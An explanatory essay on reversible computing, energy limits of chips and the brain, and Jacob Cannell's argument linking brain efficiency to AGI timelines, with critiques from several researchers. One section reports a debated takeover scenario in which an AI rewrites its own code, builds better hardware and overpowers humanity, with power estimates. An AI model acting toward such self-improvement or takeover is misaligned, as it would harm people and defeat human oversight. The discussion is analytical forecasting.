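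Even a little serial work, in which each step depends on the one before, limits the savings. In the model, if 1% of a large problem is serial, the energy lost to speed falls to about one ten-thousandth of what a single processor would lose. For a trillion operations, that is still 100 million times the loss in a fully parallel calculation.

Uncomputation makes the serial part harder because it adds steps. Thumann and Soloveichik show that under a fixed deadline, every added step leaves less time for the others. If uncomputation doubles the number of steps, each step has half as long and loses twice as much energy, so the total energy lost to running at speed quadruples.

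Frank, commenting on the forum Hacker News as mikepfrank, argues that slow hardware suits AI because throughput limits AI more than delay does. His argument is most convincing for work that can run in large batches. It is less convincing for a chatbot, which has to produce each piece of text before it can start the next while its user waits.

### Where the factors of 100 and 4,000 come from

The largest projections for reversible chips come from Frank's former group at Sandia and from Vaire, which hired Frank in 2024. In a 2022 talk, Frank projected up to about 100 times as much switching per chip within the same heat limit. Sandia National Laboratories' *Stretching the thermodynamic limits of HPC efficiency* says more than 100 times "should be attainable". Boing Boing's *Breakthrough in reversible computing technology* (2025) quotes Earley as saying that a 4,000-fold improvement is possible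 in principle over 10 to 15 years.

Frank explained on Hacker News, again as mikepfrank, that the 4,000 figure came from one of his talks and includes some gains from better transistors. The closest match in Frank and Edwards's 2023 talk is a factor of 4,951, which compares a future adiabatic gate with an ordinary gate of 2022. It is the product of three gains.

| Gate | Energy per switch | Gain over previous row |
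|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 2022, standard voltage | 490 aJ | – |
| Ordinary, 2037, standard voltage | 240 aJ | 2 times |
| Ordinary, 2037, best low voltage | 9.8 aJ | 25 times |
| Adiabatic, 0.245 volts | 0.099 aJ | 99 times |

Ordinary chips could also achieve the first two gains. Only the factor of about 100 comes from adiabatic switching, so the two headline figures are different ways of reporting the same result.

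In the model, each chip uses only about 10 milliwatts. At 0.099 attojoules per switch, that allows 10¹⁷ switches per second, about a quarter of what an ordinary 2037 chip could do on 100 watts at standard voltage. Four slow chips could therefore replace one ordinary chip, a modest increase in hardware for such a large energy saving, provided every gate on the slow chips does useful work. An ordinary chip leaves most of its gates idle to avoid overheating.

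Frank and Edwards call their results preliminary. Their model leaves out current that tunnels through the transistors' gate insulation and the extra circuitry that reversible logic needs. It also assumes that thermal noise causes no trouble when a transistor channel holds only 27 kT. Sandia's simulations of complete circuits gave a similar factor, up to 5,000. However, they used a simple circuit in an old 350-nanometer process, whose ordinary transistors use far more energy than modern ones. Sandia still expects to save more than 99% of the energy after allowing for the extra circuitry, a factor of at least 100.

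The power supply could remove most of this advantage. With inductors built into the chip, the resonator limits the saving to a factor of about 13. An ordinary gate at 0.245 volts would use 40 attojoules, so the adiabatic gate would use at least about 3, which is about a third of what an ordinary gate uses at its best voltage. Sandia simulated a resonator with a quality factor of about 3,000, using a simplified load, and Boing Boing reports that Vaire expects a planned micromechanical resonator to recover 99.97% of the energy. Either resonator would be good enough for the hundredfold gain. By comparison, Science News reports a 30% saving for Ice River.

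Frank's 2022 talk lists further requirements. Designers have to deliver the oscillating supply across the whole chip and keep the energy drawn in each cycle nearly constant, even though the data affect it. They also need efficient reversible algorithms, software that can lay out large adiabatic circuits, and transistors that leak very little.

Chip area must also be cheap. In Frank's S2LAL circuits, an AND gate takes 14 transistors instead of the usual six, and each clock cycle needs at least eight gradual voltage changes. DeBenedictis has since designed a version that is about half as complex.

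Vaire aims to have a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028, according to von Hippel. Frank wrote on Hacker News that there was still "a long way to go" before anyone demonstrated 100-fold or 1,000-fold savings in practice.

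## Why would an efficiency ceiling affect when AGI arrives?

AI will keep running on conventional computers until reversible chips deliver the savings that Frank and others project. Conventional computers can perform only a limited number of operations per joule. That limit need not delay AGI, since a builder can always use more electricity. Cannell linked the limit to when AGI arrives by comparing chips with the human brain.

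### From the brain to a date for AGI

Cannell gave the argument in a few sentences at the start of *Brain Efficiency*. Written out as steps, it is:

1. Conventional computers have a practical limit on operations per joule, and Moore's Law ends as chips approach it.
2. The brain is already close to the same limit.
3. AGI needs hardware that matches the brain.
4. Hardware good enough for AGI will therefore arrive only when chips are also close to the limit, near the end of Moore's Law.

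Cannell applied the conclusion only to "worlds where brains are efficient" and spent most of the post arguing that ours is one of them. He also restricted it to non-exotic, irreversible machines, a restriction that *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023) stressed. The conclusion also gives only an earliest date, because someone still has to work out how to program the hardware.

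Cannell contrasted this with the opposite case, in which the brain is about a million times less efficient than a conventional computer could be. Chips would then match the brain long before they reached their own limit. AGI would probably come well before Moore's Law slowed, and hardware could still improve about a million-fold afterward.

| | Brain near the limit | Brain a million times below it |
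|---|---|---|
| Power that a computer at the limit needs to match a 10-watt brain | About 10 watts | About 10 microwatts |
| Efficiency gain left once chips match the brain per joule | Little | About a million-fold |
| Earliest date for AGI | Near the end of Moore's Law | Probably well before it |

Cannell thought that a million-fold gain would take "perhaps two decades" at current rates, but that is too short for energy efficiency. A million-fold gain is about 20 doublings, so efficiency would have to double every year. Koomey and Naffziger found that it doubled every 2.6 years after 2000, and at that rate the gain would take about 52 years. But Cannell worried that AI systems might achieve the gain themselves in much less time.

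### The dispute with Yudkowsky

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from about human ability to far beyond it. In a hard takeoff, this takes months at most, perhaps only days. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, expects something like a hard takeoff. Cannell disputes that prediction in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023).

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky estimated that the brain uses roughly half a million times as much energy to compute as thermodynamics requires at body temperature. His reason was that a neuron has to pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of its fibers before it can fire another fast spike. He contrasted this with ATP synthase, the molecular machine that makes the cell's fuel, which may be close to 100% efficient, but which evolution has had over 1.5 billion years to refine.

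Cannell rounded Yudkowsky's figure of half a million up to six orders of magnitude and called the claim badly wrong, but the two writers may have meant different limits. Cannell's practical limit includes the energy that keeps bits reliable, which for an abrupt switch is about 83 times the Landauer limit. If Yudkowsky meant the Landauer limit, his figure would put the brain only about 6,000 times above the level that reliability requires. Cannell replied that Yudkowsky must have meant conventional computing, because ion pumping would be irrelevant in a comparison with, for example, a superconducting reversible machine.

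The brain's efficiency matters to takeoff because it affects how much an AI could gain by redesigning its hardware. In Cannell's summary of Yudkowsky's scenario, an AI slightly smarter than its makers rewrites its own code, becomes much more capable, and then builds far better computers with nanotechnology. To illustrate the hardware step, Cannell assumed in the comments that an AI equal to one human brain needs 10 graphics chips (GPUs) and 10 kilowatts, and that overpowering humanity takes the equivalent of 10 billion brains.

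| | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Present hardware | 100 billion | 100 terawatts |
| Hardware a million times more efficient | Equivalent of 100,000 | 100 megawatts |

The first machine cannot be built in the near term, while an ordinary power plant could run the second. Cannell said he would agree more with Yudkowsky if nanotechnology could easily produce computers a million times more efficient than the brain.

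The example depends heavily on the figure of 10 billion brains. One commenter thought the equivalent of 10 million people would probably be enough, which lowers the power needed on present hardware to 100 gigawatts, or the output of about 100 large power plants. The LessWrong user habryka argued that a superintelligence could build "a brain the size of a factory", and that chip supply would limit it more than energy would.

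Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether better chips were relevant to a hard takeoff, because designing and manufacturing them takes too long for a change that happens within months. A fast improvement would have to come from better code, more training or more of the existing chips, and the efficiency of the brain's hardware doesn't directly limit any of these. Cannell answered that the brain's software is probably efficient too, since the same evolutionary process produced it. He described this argument as softer than the one about energy, but it matters more for a takeoff on existing machines.

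### Does AGI need as much computation as a brain?

Yudkowsky also had reasons to think that AGI could need less computation than a brain, regardless of the brain's energy efficiency. One is that neurons are slow: a typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so anything the brain does in a moment of perception must take no more than about 100 sequential steps. A processor can carry out a billion sequential steps in a second. It can do the work of many slow parallel units by taking their steps in turn, but the reverse is not possible in general. The brain may therefore use parallel methods for tasks that a sequential method could do with less computation. Similarly, precise transistors can imitate noisy neurons more easily than neurons can imitate transistors.

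Cannell replied that this neglects the energy needed to move data. A fast processor with a small memory must keep fetching numbers from elsewhere, while the brain stores each connection's strength at the synapse that uses it. He also argued that the brain's circuits perform tasks such as vision in close to the fewest possible steps. Byrnes accepted that this might be true of vision but saw less reason to believe it of planning or reasoning. Neurons are too slow to run a method that needs thousands of quick steps, so evolution could not have found one.

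Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have since argued, in *How smart could a superintelligence get?* from *If Anyone Builds It*, that an AI on current hardware could think 10,000 times faster than a human, even if replacing each neural spike took 1,000 transistor operations. They present this as what transistors allow, not as a forecast. Their calculation is based on switching speed, whereas Cannell's objection concerns memory.

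A more serious problem for dating AGI, according to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, is that the computation it needs depends on how much its builders know. Better knowledge of how to build a mind lowers the requirement, and no one knows by how much. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the brain performs about 10 trillion operations per second and predicted strong AI by about 2010, when he expected supercomputers to be that fast. Supercomputers reached that speed in time, but strong AI had not been built. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that a later forecast based on the brain, which centered on the 2050s, now looks too late.

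### How far 2021 chips were from their limit

If the brain is near the limit, the date for AGI depends on how near the chips are. Cannell estimated that GPUs in 2021 were one to two orders of magnitude away, using a simple calculation:

- A GPU has about 10¹⁰ transistors and runs at about 10⁹ cycles per second. If half the transistors switch in each cycle, it makes 5 × 10¹⁸ switches per second.
- The smallest reasonably reliable switch moves one electron through one volt, which takes 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. The whole chip would then need about 1 watt.
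- An actual GPU used about 100 watts, or 100 times as much.
- Each transistor also needs perhaps ten short segments of wire, each with a similar minimum energy. This raises the minimum to about 10 watts and reduces the gap to a factor of 10.

The same method gives a factor of about 60 for the H100 before counting wires, and about 6 after. Cannell's range also falls between other calculated limits, from Frank and Edwards's tenfold to Ho and colleagues' 207-fold. But the range applies to a chip doing "all the same logic at the same speed", so it leaves out savings from using fewer switches per useful operation.

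Cannell expected chips to gain less than a factor of ten in energy efficiency in practice. Drawing on Cavin and colleagues, he described a final generation of GPUs with 100 times the transistor density but only about three times the energy efficiency. Such a chip would have 3 trillion transistors and need about 10 kilowatts to run them all at full speed.

### Parity in total or per joule

"Matching the brain" can mean doing as much computation as the brain in total, or doing as much per joule. The argument works only if it means computation per joule.

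The power a machine needs is the computation required per second divided by its operations per joule. A ceiling on efficiency therefore sets a minimum power for a given rate of computation. It rules out AGI only if no one can supply that power or is willing to pay for it. The table shows what a machine would need to match a brain that uses 10 watts, with electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

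| Efficiency compared with the brain | Power | Electricity per year |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 10 watts | $9 |
| 30 times lower | 300 watts | $260 |
| 100 times lower | 1 kilowatt | $880 |
| 10,000 times lower | 100 kilowatts | $88,000 |
| 100,000 times lower | 1 megawatt | $880,000 |

By Cannell's estimate, a single 2021 GPU could do about as many operations per second as a brain. It used about 300 watts to the brain's 10, so it was 30 times less efficient. If AGI only requires matching the brain's operations per second, regardless of power use, arithmetic speed was no longer an obstacle in 2021, and further progress in chips won't affect when AGI arrives.

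If AGI requires chips to match the brain's energy efficiency, the conclusion does follow. Chips had to become 30 times more efficient to match the brain, and Cannell thought they could become only 10 to 100 times more efficient before reaching their limit. At best they would be about three times as efficient as the brain, and they might never match it.

AGI, as usually defined, doesn't have to match the brain's energy efficiency. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, objected in the comments that AGI is software that does all important intellectual tasks as well as the brain, "cost be damned". Another commenter, Vaniver, pointed out that birds fly very efficiently, but airplanes succeeded by burning far more fuel to go faster. Cannell had written that AGI is "implicitly/explicitly defined in terms of brain parity", but that phrase doesn't specify which kind of parity.

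### A thousand GPUs for a month

Another statement in *Brain Efficiency* seems to contradict the claim that AGI must wait for better chips. Cannell concluded that anyone who knew the brain's remaining secrets could train a brain-sized model in about a month on about 1,000 of the GPUs then available, at a cost of about $1 million.

Memory determines the number of GPUs. One GPU could do the arithmetic needed to run the model at the brain's own speed, but it had less than a thousandth of the memory needed to store the strengths of a brain's connections. About 1,000 GPUs together could store them, and would have enough arithmetic capacity to run about 1,000 copies of the model at that speed. In a month, the copies would gather about 83 years of experience in total. Cannell assumed that the copies could pool what they learned, which would make them nearly as good as one copy learning 1,000 times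 faster.

Each copy would use about 1 kilowatt, 100 times as much as a brain. The whole system would use a megawatt, and its electricity for the month would cost about $72,000, only 7% of the budget. When Byrnes suggested that algorithms mattered more than efficient hardware, Cannell agreed that knowledge was the obstacle and wrote that with that knowledge "we would be training AGI right now".

A budget of $1 million is tiny, and a government willing to spend $1 billion could have managed with chips that did a thousandth as much computing per dollar. If computing per dollar doubles every two to three years, chips were at that level 20 to 30 years before 2021. Such a machine might have needed a gigawatt and been very hard to connect, but the efficiency ceiling would not have prevented it. So although Cannell put chips within a factor of 100 of their limit, saying that 2021 was already near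 the end of Moore's Law doesn't seem to reconcile the two statements.

### Cheap enough to replace a worker

The two statements fit together better if a "feasible" AGI is one cheap enough to compete with human labor. Cannell wrote in the comments that AGI "is only economically viable if it outcompetes humans" and so cannot be 10,000 times less energy-efficient than they are. He called an AI that costs billions of dollars to train and needs a megawatt to do one office worker's job "economically near worthless". Its electricity alone would cost about $880,000 a year.

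Cannell estimated that renting hardware for one copy of the brain-sized model would cost about $5,000 a year, or $20,000 on the more expensive chips sold to data centers, both less than a programmer's salary. On chips 100 times less cost-effective, the same copy would have cost $500,000 to $2 million a year, and few employers would have paid for it. AGI would then have become competitive only in the last few orders of magnitude of chip improvement, although a rich enough builder could have made one earlier.

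This reading is the most defensible, but it makes the link to the brain's efficiency much weaker. Suppose a worker costs $50 an hour and hardware costs ten times as much as electricity, as it did for the H100. An AI could use about 45 kilowatts and still break even, which is 4,500 times the power of a brain. By that measure, GPUs had passed the threshold by a wide margin by 2021, so further progress toward the ceiling was unnecessary. The threshold also depends on wages, chip prices and how much computation the software needs.

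The first AGI would not have to cover its running costs by doing ordinary work. A company might run one at a loss to learn from it, or use it for research worth far more than a salary. Power is a stricter limit for machines that carry their own supply. Cannell mentioned self-driving cars, whose computers are limited to about 200 watts, only 20 times what the brain uses.

Cannell accepted that energy is not a "taut constraint" on early AGI, meaning a limit that builders would run up against, but maintained that it would be one for superintelligence. He estimated that the world could power billions of brain-sized agents at 1 kilowatt each without dramatically expanding its energy production, or up to a trillion at the brain's 10 watts.

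## Is the brain near the limit for an irreversible computer?

The brain uses about 10 watts by Cannell's figure and about 20 by other common estimates. In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell estimated that an irreversible computer would need at least 0.2 to 2 watts to do the same work. He concluded that the brain is within about an order of magnitude of the limit for a computer of its size. His estimate of the minimum has separate parts for nerve fibers and synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to the next.

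### Energy in the wiring

For the fibers, Cannell used the tile model that Zhirnov and Cavin had developed for dense chips. He divided each fiber into segments about 1 nanometer long and assumed that each segment must dissipate a minimum energy to pass on a bit. That minimum is 1 electronvolt for a reliable signal, or 0.1 electronvolts for a noisy one that needs error correction. In round numbers, a reliable signal uses 10⁻¹⁹ joules per bit per nanometer. The power for the whole brain is then

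10¹⁸ nanometers × 10 bits per second × 10⁻¹⁹ joules = 1 watt

or 0.1 watts with the noisy signal.

The length of a million kilometers is close to the independent estimate in AI Impacts' *Transmitting fibers in the brain*, which is about 850,000 kilometers, with a range of 760,000 to 920,000. AI Impacts multiplied the number of neurons of each type by their typical fiber length, then added the long insulated fibers, whose total length other researchers had estimated from stained tissue. Using 850,000 kilometers lowers the answer only to 0.85 watts.

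The bit rate is less certain. Cannell took 10 bits per second from studies of individual neurons, but his estimate for synapses assumes an average of one electrical pulse, or spike, every two seconds. Each spike would then have to carry 20 bits, though a spike at that rate can carry at most about 12 if neurons time their spikes to the nearest millisecond. If each spike carries one bit, the wiring needs only 0.05 watts.

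The energy per nanometer is the weakest input. In a footnote, Cannell cites an estimate by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle for insulated fibers, in which a spike jumps between gaps in the insulation about 1 millimeter apart. Each jump takes about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules, or 5 × 10⁻²¹ joules per nanometer. Cannell takes this as a sign of efficiency because it is only about twice the Landauer limit for each nanometer. But it is also 20 times less than his own minimum for a reliable signal, so that minimum can't be a true limit for each nanometer of fiber. If every nanometer were a separate switch with that energy, each would fail about 30% of the time, and a signal would be lost within a few nanometers. Real spikes travel many centimeters because large numbers of ions charge a whole stretch of fiber together.

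### Energy in the synapses

Cannell estimated that the brain has 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, each active about once every two seconds, which makes 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second. He counted each event as one to ten multiplications, in which the synapse multiplies the incoming signal by the strength of the connection. The brain would then perform 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations per second.

A synapse represents numbers by amounts of charge, so its precision depends on how many charge carriers take part. Suppose that N carriers each go astray with probability p. The number of bits they can represent is the information in a perfect count minus the uncertainty due to noise:

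bits = log₂ N − ½ log₂[2πe N p(1 − p)]

At the brain's signal voltage of about 70 millivolts, Cannell put p at 0.06. The constants then nearly cancel, leaving bits ≈ ½ log₂ N, where N is the number of carriers, so each extra bit takes four times as many carriers. Eight bits need 4⁸ = 65,536 carriers, which Cannell rounded to 100,000. The table assumes 0.1 electronvolts per carrier.

| Precision | Carriers | Energy per operation | Power at 10¹⁴ operations per second | Power at 10¹⁵ |
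|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 65,536 | 6,600 eV | 0.1 W | 1 W |
| 5 bits | 1,024 | 100 eV | 0.0016 W | 0.016 W |
| 4 bits | 256 | 26 eV | 0.0004 W | 0.004 W |

The result depends far more on precision than on anything else. Cannell gave three reasons for choosing 8 bits. Artificial neural networks need about 5 to 8 bits per connection to learn well, measurements of synapses in the hippocampus suggest an average of about 5 bits, and 8 bits is roughly where digital multipliers start to need less energy than analog ones. Only the first two are evidence about the brain, and both are consistent with 5 bits, which would reduce the power 64-fold.

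Cannell accepted that most synapses are less precise than 8 bits, but argued that the precise ones dominate the average because their energy is so much higher. This argument recovers part of the difference. If a tenth of synapses have 8-bit precision and the rest have 5-bit, the average energy is about a ninth of what it would be if all of them had 8-bit precision.

| Input | Cannell's main value | Alternative | Effect on that part of the estimate |
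|---|---|---|---|
| Fiber length | 1,000,000 km | 850,000 km | 15% lower |
| Energy per nanometer of fiber | 1 eV | 0.1 eV | 10 times lower |
| Information per fiber | 10 bits per second | 0.5 bits per second | 20 times lower |
| Synaptic operations | 10¹⁵ per second | 10¹⁴ per second | 10 times lower |
| Synaptic precision | 8 bits | 5 bits | 64 times lower |

With all of Cannell's main values, the minimum is 2 watts, a fifth of what the brain uses. With all the alternatives, it is about 6 milliwatts, and the brain uses about 1,700 times that. So even if the model is sound, the conclusion that the brain is within a factor of ten of the limit holds only if most of the inputs are near the high end.

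### What neuroscientists have estimated

Cannell noted that his 100,000 carriers match the number of ions thought to cross a synapse's membrane during a typical transmission. He drew on an energy budget that the neuroscientists David Attwell and Simon Laughlin published in 2001. They estimated that cells use about 160,000 molecules of ATP for each packet of neurotransmitter a rodent synapse releases, mostly to pump ions back afterward. At about half an electronvolt per molecule, this is roughly 80,000 electronvolts, or 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, which is about 12 times Cannell's minimum for an 8-bit multiplication.

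Attwell and Laughlin also assumed that an arriving spike releases a packet only about a quarter of the time. Averaged over all spikes, the energy is just three times Cannell's minimum, which seems to support him, but a synapse that fails to respond to three spikes out of four can't deliver an 8-bit result for each one. Each transmission is much less precise than that, though the synapse's stored strength may have 8-bit precision.

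William Levy and Victoria Calvert's 2021 energy budget for the human cerebral cortex attributes about 3.5 watts to communication and 0.1 watts to computation, meaning the combining of signals within a neuron. The 3.5 watts is a few times Cannell's minimum for wiring. The 0.1 watts is at the bottom of his range for synapses, so the cortex may already compute with about as little energy as he thought possible. Cannell is more likely to have set the minimum too high than evolution is to have reached it exactly. Levy and Calvert estimated that a neuron computes about 100 million times less efficiently than the physical optimum.

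### Must a reliable bit lose its energy?

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a 2023 critique by the LessWrong user DaemonicSigil, disputes the physics behind these minimums. Cannell cited Frank's 2005 paper for his figure of 1 electronvolt per reliable bit, which is about 50 times the Landauer limit. DaemonicSigil pointed out that the cited passage assumes a circuit loses all its signal energy when a bit changes. Frank explains later in the paper that a circuit can recover part of that energy.

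Cannell replied that every conventional irreversible computer does lose all of it, and that Frank's later passage is about hypothetical reversible machines. He added that Landauer, Zhirnov and Cavin had also derived higher energies for reliable bits.

Both descriptions are accurate, but in the reply Cannell treats "irreversible" and "abrupt" as the same thing. The slow erasures by Jun and colleagues were irreversible, yet they used only 0.71 kT with a barrier of 13 kT. An irreversible computer could in principle erase all its bits this way, although no one has built a fast electronic computer that does. Neurons certainly operate abruptly, because ions rush through the membrane each time a neuron fires.

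### Does a multiplication need 100,000 carriers?

The critique's second objection is that nothing in physics requires a multiplication to be analog. A digital machine that multiplies two 8-bit numbers and then discards them erases at most 16 bits. At 0.02 electronvolts per bit, that takes at most 0.32 electronvolts, compared with Cannell's figure of more than 6,000. DaemonicSigil added that if the brain needs noise for some purpose, taking random bits from the surroundings yields energy.

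Cannell called the comparison "nonsense" because it ignores reliability, the design of the multiplier and the wires inside it. His objection is reasonable, because a machine reaches 0.32 electronvolts only if it uncomputes every intermediate result, which makes it a reversible computer for most of the calculation. A fairer comparison scales up the multiplier circuit that Ho and colleagues used. For 8-bit numbers, the circuit has 64 AND gates, 48 full adders and 8 half adders, or about 1,800 transistors.

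| Method for one 8-bit multiplication | Least energy |
|---|---|
| Discard only the two inputs | 0.32 eV |
| Irreversible gates, each erasing at the Landauer limit | About 2.5 eV |
| Irreversible gates with abrupt 1 eV switches, without wires | 180–1,800 eV |
| The same gates with ten 1 eV wire segments per transistor | 2,000–20,000 eV |
| Noisy analog carriers | 6,600 eV |

The second row assumes that the gates and adders together discard about 140 bits. The next two rows assume that between a tenth and all of the transistors switch. Cannell's analog figure is therefore reasonable for abrupt machines, and at lower precision an analog device is more efficient than a digital one. But the computer in the second row is also irreversible, and it needs less than 1/2,000 as much energy as the analog device.

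In the discussion under *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, a commenter noted that one synaptic transmission involves about 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules and thousands of ions, all of which the cells must pump back. The commenter asked how that could be within even three orders of magnitude of the thermodynamic limit. Cannell answered that a synapse does more than pass on one bit, because it also stores a connection strength, multiplies the signal by it, and adjusts it during learning. He added that it needs many carriers to keep the result from being too noisy. The commenter replied that none of this explained why a synapse needs 10,000-fold redundancy.

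Cannell's answer explains why a synapse built from noisy carriers needs so many of them, but not why a computer that thinks as well as a brain would have to perform the same multiplications. One commenter on *Brain Efficiency* parodied the argument as asking how much brain it takes to simulate one brain. Cannell treated the number of multiplications required for intelligence as a question about software, which he argued separately.

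### Does moving a bit take energy?

Thermodynamics sets no minimum energy for moving a bit. DaemonicSigil gave the example of a hard drive drifting through space, which carries its data any distance without using energy. The energy that set it moving can be recovered when it stops. Cannell agreed that light and superconductors could carry signals almost without loss, but he thought light's wavelength was too long for the short connections on a chip and superconductors were impractical. He maintained that ordinary wires and nerve fibers have to dissipate energy along their whole length.

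Steven Byrnes, who has a doctorate in physics, examined that claim in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023). In the tile model, a bit passes along a wire as if each nanometer of wire copied it from the previous one and erased its own old value. Byrnes objected that if the voltage at one end of a 100-micrometer wire rises over a tenth of a nanosecond, the voltage along the whole wire rises almost in step. The wire's parts never hold different bits, so there is nothing to erase.

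Byrnes blamed the losses on the high voltage that transistors impose on wires. By his estimate, a wire needs only about 0.7 millivolts instead of 500, which would cut the loss about 500,000-fold. He described several ways to use such low voltages without superconductors or reversible logic:

- A pair of tiny piezoelectric blocks, which change shape under a voltage, could step up a weak signal before it reaches each transistor.
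- A microscopic mechanical switch could carry the charge of hundreds of electrons, so a much lower voltage would move it reliably.
- Transistors based on quantum tunneling would not depend on electrons climbing a thermal barrier.

He thought at least some of these were physically sound but was "not particularly holding my breath" for commercial versions.

Cannell's strongest evidence for the tile model was that it predicts the energy used by real wires. A critic commenting on his post calculated a typical wire's capacitance from standard electrical formulas, and Cannell found that it matched his model's prediction of one electron per volt per 1.2 nanometers. He thought the chance of a coincidence was negligible, but Byrnes thought it was a coincidence, though a less surprising one than it looks. A single electron produces a potential of about 1.4 volts at a distance of 1 nanometer. The same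 electrical constant sets the capacitance of a wire, so any wire of ordinary shape holds roughly one electron per volt per nanometer. The tile model and the standard formulas agree at 1 volt but not at lower voltages, where the energy in a real wire falls with the square of the voltage and the tile model's minimum does not.

Long cables provide a direct test of Cannell's minimum energy for a reliable signal. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* calculated that an Ethernet link sending 10 billion bits per second over 100 meters uses about 5 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit per nanometer, including the electronics at the ends. This is a twentieth of Cannell's minimum. Another LessWrong user, spxtr, calculated that a thick coaxial cable loses 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimeter, 200 times less than even Cannell's lower figure of 10. Cannell replied that he had been describing the fine wires inside dense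 devices, and that thick, well-insulated cables take up too much space to replace them. That may be true, but it means the minimum reflects a trade-off between energy and space instead of a thermodynamic limit.

### Size and cooling

Shorter wires use less energy, so a smaller brain could be more efficient. Cannell estimated that the brain is 10 to 100 times wider than its synapses and wiring require. Shrinking it to that size would cut the wiring energy by the same factor, though the synapses would use as much as before. He therefore claimed only that the brain is near the limit "given its size", and within a few orders of magnitude of the limit for any size.

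Cannell thought the brain is not smaller partly because it needs cooling. He divided 10 watts by a surface area of 0.01 square meters to get 1,000 watts per square meter, about the intensity of sunlight on the ground. An object that could lose this heat only by radiation would settle at about 91 °C. At the same power, a brain ten times narrower would reach about 1,150 kelvin, and one 100 times narrower would be more than half as hot as the sun's surface.

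The surface area in this calculation is too small. Cannell gave the brain a volume of 1,000 cubic centimeters, and even a smooth sphere of that volume has a surface of 0.048 square meters. With that surface, the heat output is about 200 watts per square meter, and the equilibrium temperature in empty space would be −27 °C.

Critics made the more basic objection that neither brains nor chips cool mainly by radiation. Blood carries heat out of the brain, and an engineer can pump coolant through a computer to a radiator of any size. One commenter calculated that water moving at 100 meters per second through pipes with a total cross-section of 100 square centimeters could remove 400 megawatts. Another argued that a smaller brain might not run hotter. Halving its width would halve the wiring power and double the heat flowing through each square centimeter, but the heat would travel only half as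 far.

Cannell said he had used radiation only to show how hot a brain would get without active cooling. He also noted that the second argument leaves out the synapses. Their power does not fall as the brain shrinks, so the heat they release per square centimeter rises with the square of the factor by which the brain shrinks. He was right, but this doesn't show that a smaller machine is impossible to cool. Cannell said this part of the analysis was not central and correcting it would probably change little. A critic, however, thought that one constraint that applies to brains and not machines was enough to let an AI's hardware do much better.

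### "Limits for conventional computation"

The two sides came closest to agreeing about wording. A commenter complained that Cannell often wrote that the brain was near the thermodynamic limits for computation when he meant only the limits of existing kinds of computer. Cannell called this fair and said he should at least write "limits for conventional computation". He also later regretted using the word "fundamental" in the original post.

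Critics thought the change weakened the claim considerably. Thermodynamics has outlasted every revolution in physics, so a limit based on it would hold for any machine that a future engineer or AI might build, whereas a limit based on the impracticality of superconductors or optical wiring holds only until someone makes one practical or finds a third option. DaemonicSigil accused Cannell of using the prestige of a physical law to defend an engineering argument. Another commenter added that Yudkowsky's scenario requires only one route to much better hardware, so ruling out conventional improvements is not enough.

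In reply, Cannell compared Yudkowsky's claim to a claim that an upcoming nuclear test will set the atmosphere on fire. A physicist can refute that claim by calculating what that bomb will do, without proving that no future bomb could do it. Cannell understood Yudkowsky to be describing a near-future AI running on ordinary graphics chips, and he thought reversible computing was too undeveloped to help such an AI. He described the field as little more than Michael Frank and some graduate students.

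The analogy works for an AI that improves within days on the chips it already has. Over several years, or if the AI designs new hardware, the excluded technologies matter again. Neither side emphasized that the narrower wording also leaves room for gentle erasure, low-voltage switches and smaller, better-cooled machines, which are all compatible with irreversible computing at room temperature. The claim therefore holds only if "conventional" means something close to "built from today's transistors or from neurons".

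### A prize for checking the analysis

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who found the analysis impressive but couldn't judge it, offered $250 in 2023 to anyone who seriously examined its technical claims. Cannell offered to match the sum. Gietelink Oldenziel said he would reward contributions that moved the debate forward, whichever side they supported. The contest drew more than 100 comments.

He announced four winners, who each received $150, in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023). Byrnes won for his part in the debate about wires, and spxtr for comments that included some on the coaxial cable. DaemonicSigil won for calculating the time and energy needed to erase a bit, and concluded that about kT is enough even for a reliable erasure. The fourth winner, Ege Erdil, pressed both sides to state exactly where they disagreed and was the first to suggest testing the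 model on a cable. Erdil later co-wrote *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*.

Gietelink Oldenziel had been sympathetic enough to Cannell's ideas to give a talk on them, but the contest left him "much more skeptical", and he judged that the tile model was probably invalid. He still valued Cannell's writing on the trade-offs between speed, memory and energy. His verdict carries less weight than the winners' calculations because he described himself as a layman and had not set out to decide who was right.

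### Two physicists on the Landauer limit

Joe Carlsmith asked physicists a related question in 2020, while writing a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy on how much computing power would match the brain. One of his methods used the Landauer limit to set a maximum. A brain that uses 20 watts at body temperature can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second, which Carlsmith rounded to 10²². If the brain does no more than one operation's worth of work per erased bit, 10²² operations per second should be enough to match it.

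Jess Riedel, a physicist at NTT Research, accepted the maximum but thought it "very unlikely" that the brain's computation comes anywhere near it, according to Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020). Most of what happens in the brain, such as maintaining its cells, produces entropy without computing anything. Riedel also mentioned biological systems that use billions of molecules to send roughly 5 bits. Building a useful computer near the Landauer limit appears extraordinarily hard, and he saw no reason to assume evolution had managed it.

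In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, January 23, 2020* (2020), Kaplan, then a physics professor at Johns Hopkins University, puts the brain's computation "almost certainly many orders of magnitude" below the maximum for an irreversible computer. He compares using that maximum as a limit on the brain's computation to using the world's population as a limit on the number of fraudulent votes in a US election. Neurons amplify their signals to overcome noise and rely on molecules diffusing from place to place, and both processes generate far more heat than the minimum for erasing bits.

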